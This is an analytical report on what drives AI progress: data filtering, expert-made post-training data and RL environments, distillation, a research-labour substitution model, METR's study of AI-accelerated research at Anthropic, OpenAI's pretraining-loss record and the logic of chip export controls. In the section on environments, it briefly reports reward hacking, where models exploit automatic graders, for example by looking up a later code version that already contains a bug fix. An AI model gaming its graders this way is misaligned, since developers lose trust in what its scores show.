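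A compute-efficiency gain can't measure this kind of benefit. It is the ratio of the compute two methods need to reach the same result, so it is undefined if the older method can't reach that result at all. Patel and Han accept this point and reject the conclusion that work on models mattered little between 2019 and 2024. Better designs made larger compute budgets usable, and studies of past progress will usually attribute the resulting gains to compute.

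This reply also limits what we can conclude from the data figures. The 12.0-fold gain is a compute saving measured on a small model, and a developer with an LSTM and Ultra-FineWeb still could not have built a frontier model.

### A model that changed everything at once

The combined gains can be large. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), a report from the American AI company Magic, describes a training recipe that matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The run cost about $0.5 million and used around half as much compute as GPT-3's training. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and it predicted unseen text better than every open base model Magic tested.

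The company ran the comparison on private code, recent research papers and unpublished mathematics problems, and left out any test document that closely matched something in its training data. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised the answers.

Magic credits the improvement to tens of changes in network design, the optimiser, the training objective and the selection of data, but doesn't separate their contributions. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain was 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering, 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on mathematics. A better optimiser would probably help with all four to a similar degree. The sixfold spread suggests that a good part of the gain came from the selection of data, especially as Magic wants a model for coding and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news.

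The 50-fold figure also depends on which model is used for comparison. By Magic's estimate, the open model Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2. Magic's lead on private code was 31-fold over Kimi K2, so it would be about 12-fold over Kimi K3. DeepSeek also trains on about 600 tokens per parameter, according to Mohri and colleagues. That is far more text than is ideal for a fixed training budget, but it makes the finished model cheaper to run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, reaching the same loss takes about 2.6 times as much compute at 600 tokens per parameter as at 20, so part of the gap may reflect a different commercial choice.

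Magic's engineers found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, and that they could remove some standard features from large models without harm. This supports the concern that results from small experiments may not hold at large scale, whether the experiments test designs or datasets.

### Data's share

Estimates of data's contribution range from a factor of at most 3 over 11 years to a factor of 12.0 over six. They differ partly because the longer period includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which was already over when Patel and Han's period began. They also use different measures. Ho and colleagues based the 22,000-fold figure on how well models predict Wikipedia and older collections of text. A dataset chosen because it resembles exam questions may do little to improve those predictions, but it can raise test scores a great deal. Better data therefore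 probably explains more of the newer estimates of software progress, which rely on test scores, than of the older ones.

For small models, data curation has probably contributed more than half of the improvement in test scores since 2019. Its share is likely to be smaller at the frontier, because poor text harms large models less and they gain more from scale-dependent designs, whose benefits appear only as compute grows. How much smaller is unclear, because the controlled comparisons of datasets stop at 10²² FLOP and a frontier run uses tens of thousands of times more. Ho thinks both data and scale-dependence matter, and he points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale-dependent designs do.

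Most of the gain from data came from better processing of publicly available text. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) contains about a trillion English tokens selected from FineWeb, an earlier dataset. FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and most of the other recent datasets in these experiments are selections from Common Crawl, which anyone can download. Their makers improved them by extracting text from web pages more cleanly, removing duplicates and training classifiers to recognise useful pages. Much of this progress is therefore knowledge of how to choose data, which developers can publish or copy like any other method.

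Filtering can improve a fixed collection of data only so far. It helps a model learn what is already on the web, but very few web pages show someone building an entire codebase or working through a new proof. Developers have started paying people to produce such examples or using other models to generate them.

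## Training data made by experts, software environments and other models

Developers have paid almost nothing for most of their pretraining text, because people had already written it for other purposes. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, argue that the people who wrote it deserve to be paid. They estimated the cost of paying people to write the training datasets of 64 language models from scratch. Even at low wages, each dataset would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. At one cent a word, a dataset the size of Qwen3's would cost about $270 billion.

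Post-training needs far less data than pre-training, so developers can afford to commission it. They pay experts to write or grade answers, buy or build software environments for models to practise in, and generate text with other models.

### Answers and grades from experts

The simplest kind of post-training data is a demonstration. A programmer or accountant writes a good solution to a problem, and the model learns to imitate it by predicting its tokens, as in pretraining. Each new demonstration takes more labour, so the cost rises in proportion to the amount of data.

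Automatic grading lets developers get more training from the same amount of expert labour. An expert compares several answers from the model, and the developer trains a second model to predict the expert's preferences. The second model can then score any number of new answers without the expert. Experts can also write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, which a language model uses to grade answers. But automatic graders have weaknesses, and a model trained against one for long enough will learn to exploit some of them.

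According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, most of the recent improvements in AI have come from training methods that use small datasets made by experts in fields such as programming and finance.

### Environments for practice

An environment is software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a travel website or a folder of computer code. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and startups that build environments, for a newsletter that Epoch AI published around the start of 2026. In one of their examples, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks its answer.

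Developers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores instead of examples. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts to fix a bug, and two of them pass the software's tests. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in those two attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, common training methods have no difference in scores to use, so the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted therefore wanted tasks the model already completes at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

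Tasks stop being useful for training as models improve, so developers have to keep buying harder ones. But a good web page is still useful for training the next model.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software-engineering tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000 and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000, but one such copy may support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. This cost is high partly because a long attempt may produce only one pass-or-fail result, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token.

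At those prices, a badly made task wastes compute worth more than the task itself cost. The most common fault is a grader that the model can fool. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

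Creating a task in an environment takes money and skilled labour, and developers then use compute to generate thousands of scored attempts at it. They can also save the successful attempts and use them as demonstrations. One founder said developers behind the frontier often prefer using demonstrations because RL is difficult to run at large scale.

### Text generated by models

Developers also have models write training text, for example by rewriting web pages as lessons or by inventing problems and solving them. This needs some human planning, but most of the cost is compute.

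In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl argues that projects that publish their models should spend much more of their compute on data, at least 80%. Idahl bases this on studies reporting that filtering, curation and generated text together make training 6 to 9 times as efficient.

The case is weaker than those figures suggest if a project trains only one model. With 80% of the compute used, the remaining fifth has to be five times as efficient to break even, so a gain of 6 to 9 times is equivalent to having 1.2 to 1.8 times the original compute budget. The argument depends on reusing the dataset, and Idahl points out that data keeps its value over several generations of models, while a single model is often out of date within months. A developer whose data is already good would also gain less.

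Text generated by one model can give another model more training on what the first has already learned. To add new information, the developer needs another source, such as a program that checks proofs and rejects the wrong ones. Mathematics and coding have good checkers of this kind.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can supply its probability for every possible next word, so the student learns more from each position than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the word the author wrote. A developer who can see only the teacher's finished answers doesn't get those probabilities but still gets clear text that fits the task.

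The best-known measured case is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Both models are tiny and old by current standards, so the compute ratio may not hold for models that carry out long tasks.

The 3% also excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. A developer that had to train both models would use 103% of BERT's compute, so the saving applies only to the second model. A developer that can use someone else's teacher needs only the 3%. This gives leading developers a reason to restrict access to their models' outputs. It is also why Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped the Chinese company DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model.

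Distillation is much less useful for building models better than the best existing ones. Training rewards the student for matching the teacher, so a perfect student would only be as good as its teacher. If the best model in the world took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation could reproduce its abilities with less compute, but using 10²⁵ FLOP to distill it wouldn't produce a better model.

A student can still surpass its teacher if the developer improves the teacher's output first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on the combined output of eight models kept most of the benefit of averaging them. A developer can also have the teacher attempt each problem many times and train the student only on the correct solutions, in which case the improvement comes from checking the solutions.

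### GPT-4o and o3

Figures from OpenAI show how much post-training can add. In November 2026, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which lists the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same unseen code from the company's codebase.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

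| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses differ by no more than 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's public version of the index, o3 has a similar score of 147.

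OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly by increasing pretraining, by about another factor of 10 according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o, less than half of o3's gain. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

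Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss figures are imperfect because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

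### What produced the gain

The 22 points are not all due to better data. OpenAI also changed the training method and spent compute on RL, and o3, as a reasoning model, uses more compute on each question. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI used some mixture of RL on automatically graded problems and training on high-quality examples. Some of the gain may also come from pretraining a different model, GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from it.

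Pachocki sees post-training mostly as a way to make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced. This is plausible because reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. The comparison shows that OpenAI could greatly improve its models without better pretraining, but not that it could have skipped pretraining.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) is the best attempt to measure the contribution across many models. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the pretraining loss of each one's base model. Among models with equal loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so changes outside pretraining account for about 52% of the pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. This figure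 includes the combined effects of training methods, environments, distillation and extra compute used when answering, and it may not apply to the leading closed models.

Timing suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning was important. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it adopted this method. If so, industry-wide growth in chips or data was not enough to cause the change. This evidence is only circumstantial, and other people attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents that help with research.

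Compute clearly helped, but there is no good estimate of how much. Epoch AI cites a finding that early reasoning models did as well on hard science and mathematics questions as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. Faisal also reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. These figures make it hard to attribute the recent gains to larger training runs alone.

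Environments probably determine which tasks models improve at. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on tests dominated by programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, better graders would do more to improve models at law or management than another batch of mathematics problems would.

Post-training is also no longer the main source of progress at OpenAI. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but has fallen by 0.156 a year since February.

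### What developers spend

Developers rarely publish what they pay for data. Most figures come from industry insiders, press reports or investors, such as Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, and they disagree badly:

| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made data, all developers | About 2025 | Over $10 billion | *Feeding the machine* |
| Environments, Anthropic | Year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion discussed | Barber and Denain |
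| Environments, Anthropic | 2025 | Tens of millions | Wing VC |
| Research compute, Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI |
| Compute for answering users, Anthropic | 2025 | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Research compute, OpenAI | 2026, projected | About $19 billion | Barber and Denain |

Wing VC expected Anthropic's spending on environments to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, to a total still well under $1 billion. The difference may partly be because Wing VC counted only outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Anthropic was also still discussing the plan to spend $1 billion, and may not have spent it. The income of the large data companies is uncertain too. For Scale AI in 2024, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis gives more than $1.4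 billion.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $2.9 billion on staff, purchased data and everything else besides compute. Its staff and data together therefore cost less than its research compute. About five companies account for most of the $10 billion spent on expert data, an average of roughly $2 billion each. If Anthropic had spent that much, it would have had only $0.9 billion left for salaries and all other costs. It probably spent less than the average, or the insiders' estimate is too high.

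"Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs" argues that data for post-training already costs more than the additional compute needed to use it. The prices of software environments don't support this. A $200 task costs 8% as much as the $2,400 of compute spent training on it, and a $2,000 task costs 83% as much. Only the rare $20,000 tasks clearly cost more than the compute.

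A large data budget also requires a large compute budget. If Anthropic had spent $1 billion entirely on tasks costing $2,000 each, it could have bought 500,000 of them, and training on them would have taken another $1.2 billion of compute. At $200 each, it could have bought 5 million tasks, and training would have taken $12 billion of compute. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At the 2025 rate, all developers together would spend about an eighth of that on expert data in ten years.

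### Is data scarce again?

Good post-training data is scarce, even though developers spend much less on it than on compute. Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck, and one founder said their company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce good enough tasks. More compute does not remove this limit, because RL on poor tasks wastes compute.

The shortage differs from the expected shortage of web text because people can keep making new tasks, and any developer with money can hire them. Many suppliers sell the same environment to several developers and charge four or five times as much for exclusive use. Where a program can check the answers, compute and other models can do much of the remaining work. Data is most likely to limit progress in fields where only an experienced person can tell good work from bad.

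The kind of personal records Kai-Fu Lee had in mind are of little help here. A list of someone's payments or takeout orders contains no task for a model to attempt and no way to grade the result. Records of people at work are more useful. Barber and Denain mention that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from their users' data, and software companies like Salesforce know which jobs their customers find difficult. This could give a developer with many professional users an advantage, much like the loop Lee described, but that advantage depends on what those users do with the product, not on a country's population.

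## Researchers, computing power for experiments, and AI that does research

Better filters, training recipes and graders come from research, which needs both people and compute for experiments. Talent and experimental compute therefore improve models mostly through algorithms and data. How much each matters depends on whether a laboratory short of one can make up for it with the other.

### What happens when only the researchers double

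Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a standard formula from economics:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

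Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, and the two have equal weight. Doubling both would double its research effort. If the laboratory adds researchers but no compute, the result depends on σ:

| σ | Research effort with 2 times the researchers | Research effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
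| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitution) | 1.50 | 50.5 |

At σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so additional researchers have none to run experiments with. Any value below 1 limits how much a laboratory can increase its research effort by adding researchers alone. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double that effort. At 1 or above there is no limit, because researchers can keep replacing experiments with careful thought about which ones to run.

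Setting σ to 0.5 or 2.58 gives similar results when a laboratory doubles its staff, but results that differ 18-fold when its labour grows 100-fold. No company can hire on that scale, but one whose researchers were AI programs might be able to reach it by copying them, which is why economists now care so much about σ.

Research effort then improves algorithms, whose quality is A, at this rate:

yearly gain in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

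Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort makes algorithms improve only 1.6 times as fast. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. With σ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, a laboratory that doubled its researchers and bought no chips would speed up its progress by about 22%.

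### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company did its research as cheaply as it could, and so shifted towards whichever input became cheaper. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, which is about 1.4 when σ is 0.5 and about 6 when σ is 2.58.

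They fitted the data in two ways. With raw compute as the input, the estimated σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour good substitutes. With the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run as the input, meaning its research compute divided by the compute it used for training, the estimated σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

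Both versions start from the fact that compute took a growing share of these companies' budgets. Compute also became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that spends a growing share of its money on compute as compute gets cheaper is substituting it for researchers, so the raw-compute version implies that the two are substitutes.

Near-frontier experiments became more expensive, however, because frontier models grew faster than chips improved. At Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute and chip performance, a frontier-scale experiment costs about 3.3 times as much each year, while wages rise far more slowly. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on these experiments despite their rising price probably can't do without them.

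Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The weakness of the frontier-experiments version is its figures for research compute, which developers don't publish year by year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. The research compute they were trying to explain was also always a third of the training compute they used to explain it, which is probably a large part of why this version accounts for 98% of the variation.

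The ratio itself is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the ratio could distort both estimates if it changed over time, though not if the ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout. The data also cover only 27 observations from four companies, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

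The study doesn't settle the disagreement, but it helps identify the main question, which is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier's compute predicts the result at full scale, a developer can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But scale-dependent innovations, and Magic's finding that many improvements to tiny models don't carry over to big ones, suggest that at least some experiments will need more compute as frontier models grow.

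### What talent costs and where it works

AI researchers tend to feel more limited by a shortage of talent than by a shortage of compute. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *"The Main Resource is the Human"*. Respondents were more likely to name talent than compute as important to their projects' success, as a priority for extra money, and as a limit on which projects they took on.

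This seems to contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents thought halving researcher effort would have slowed the past decade's progress less than halving the fall in computing costs would have. But that survey asked how much each input had contributed to past progress across the whole field, while the 2023 survey asked what more of each would add to people's own work. Most AI researchers don't train frontier models, and someone whose experiments fit on a few chips may well gain more from a good colleague than from more compute. The 2023 survey is therefore weaker evidence about the companies that spend billions on compute.

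*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. Most of the rest was spent on computing hardware, and only 2% to 6% on energy. A shortcut is to treat an input's share of the budget as its elasticity, which implies that 1% more staff would have added 0.3% to 0.5% to the effort behind these models.

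Anthropic's spending in 2025 fits that range, because labour made up at most 41% of its costs excluding compute for answering users. The true value of talent could be higher, since companies may not be able to hire as many people with experience of very large training runs as they want.

Talent has also become less concentrated in the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) studied the authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

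| Authors of accepted papers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. Researchers returning to China were therefore not the main reason the American share fell. China's share seems to have grown because more of its new graduates stayed in China.

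In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025), at Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the people who wrote five of DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. China can evidently train people able to build a leading model, although we can't tell from a list of authors how much the company depended on the minority with foreign experience, or on methods published abroad.

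### AI as research labour

AI programs now do some of this work. Whitfill and Wu give a simple formula for their contribution in the extreme case where an AI program can do everything a human researcher can:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

A company's research labour is its number of human researchers (H) plus the number of AI researchers it can run. The second number depends on the compute available for running AI (K_inf), the quality of the algorithms (A) and a constant for the compute that one AI researcher needs (c). A developer can therefore buy compute in place of some human talent. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips to run 4,000 AI researchers. If better algorithms halve the compute that each AI researcher needs, the company's research labour grows from 5,000 to 9,000 without any hiring or new chips.

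Existing AI programs can do only some research tasks, which may limit the gain. Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. In the extreme case, it doesn't make up for it at all. In that case, if AI took over 80% of a laboratory's work at no cost, the staff could all move to the remaining 20%, and the laboratory would get at most five times as much done. In Tadepalli's model, better AI also reduces the share of the work that only humans can do, which raises this limit.

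Choosing which experiments to run is an important part of research, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

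The result is direct evidence that better research labour can save compute, since a 2.3-fold gain means reaching the same result with 43% of the computation. But eight tasks are a small sample. Tasks that many people and models can attempt must also use far less compute than experiments near the frontier, where it is most doubtful that labour can replace compute.

The most detailed study inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

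METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and using models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

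Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that could help other developers move faster.

nostalgebraist's comparison of the two companies suggests a rival explanation, that Anthropic's speed-up was the delayed effect of the reinforcement learning advance that had sped up OpenAI in 2024. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's jump, because agents were still poor then. METR itself thinks non-AI factors probably played a part in late 2025. However, METR's staff saw how Anthropic's researchers were using AI, and a comparison of public trends can't rule out different causes for two similar jumps.

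Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's finding, if correct, counts against the most extreme view of how far compute limits research, which is that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. He thinks the finding doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

The formula for research effort supports that caution. METR's figures imply that AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been otherwise. With equal weights and progress proportional to research effort, that speed-up would require 2.3 times the labour if σ is 2.58, and 4 times if σ is 0.5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much labour AI added, so the speed-up is compatible with either value of σ. Davidson adds that hiring or compute for experiments may also have grown faster than before.

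Good benchmark scores may also exaggerate how much work AI can take over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The comparison covers the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a person would need. The forecast tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This gap makes it unlikely that the companies can already replace researchers entirely with copies of a model, though AI can still contribute by saving researchers hours on short tasks.

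### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is another way to track research progress, because reinforcement learning and extra thinking time don't affect this loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. At each position in a text, the analyst takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then averages the results.

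overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

Most of that improvement is recent. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with a similar loss, and Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, who analysed the record for METR, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, with loss falling 7.1 times as fast after that date as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

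Scaling laws predict the opposite. If compute grows at a steady rate and the methods stay the same, loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches its floor. Either compute must have jumped in early 2026 or something else must have changed, and OpenAI's chart doesn't show which. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

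### Why the loss fell faster

AI research labour is one possible explanation for the sevenfold change in the trend. The timing fits, since Anthropic's speed-up began only a few months earlier, and researchers at OpenAI also use AI heavily. But if AI helped OpenAI about as much as METR thinks it helped Anthropic, research would have gone less than twice as fast, which can't easily explain a change that large.

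A delayed increase in scale could explain more. In a pseudonymous post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the human research it had accumulated, and then used chips it already had for a few runs, each larger than the last. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for this before GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

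On this account, the slow fall in earlier years and the faster fall in recent months are part of one trend. Cotra and Denain's two lines imply a total fall of about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, or just under 0.05 a year. That average is about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the recent one.

The next models should help show why the loss has recently fallen faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that another avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the recent rate, about a year and a half at the average rate, and more than three years at the old one. If the recent fall came from a backlog of ideas and idle chips, progress should slow once OpenAI has used them up.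 If AI labour is driving it, the pace should hold or increase.

The steep fall could also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measured loss only on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

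Ivanov provides some evidence against this worry. For the open models in his study, he measured loss separately on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and using one instead of another didn't change his main result. But the comparison doesn't include OpenAI's models, and losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly.

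### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, provides a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR, in its updated analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable, but the shapes of the curves are still informative.

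They suggest that much of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration was catching up. Anthropic, whose pretraining had not stalled, shows a milder change. That change makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration is purely an artefact of its data, and leaves room for a cause that both companies share. AI research labour is the obvious candidate, especially as METR found no faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. The evidence is still indirect, because a few large models released in one year can change the trend for many reasons.

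Loss falling seven times as fast also doesn't mean that AI capability grew seven times as fast. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. In a December 5 note, three METR researchers proposed that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If so, OpenAI relied mostly on improving this skill in 2024 and 2025 and more on pretraining in 2026, while capability rose fairly steadily. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports, but the explanation fits the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3.

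## Why export controls target chips and not data

An input to AI progress, however important, gives a government leverage over a rival only if the government or its allies can keep the rival from getting it and the rival cannot quickly replace it. The transformer is important but gives no such leverage, because its inventors published it. Advanced chips come closest to meeting both conditions.

### Which inputs a state can withhold

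Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Chips are both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that anyone who wants to run a computation must own a chip or rent time on one, and that whoever has the chip can disconnect an unwelcome user. And while a chip is busy with one company's training run, another company can't use it.

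Unlike chips, datasets and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost once they are public, and taking the original off a website does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Sastry and colleagues rated each input from low to high on how easily a government could detect, count and withhold it. The other columns here combine their account with the evidence on data and talent from earlier sections:

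| Input | Can others copy it? | Detect | Count | Withhold | Who holds it | How soon a substitute appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No | High | High | High | A few companies in the US and allied countries | Years, or decades for the hardest machines |
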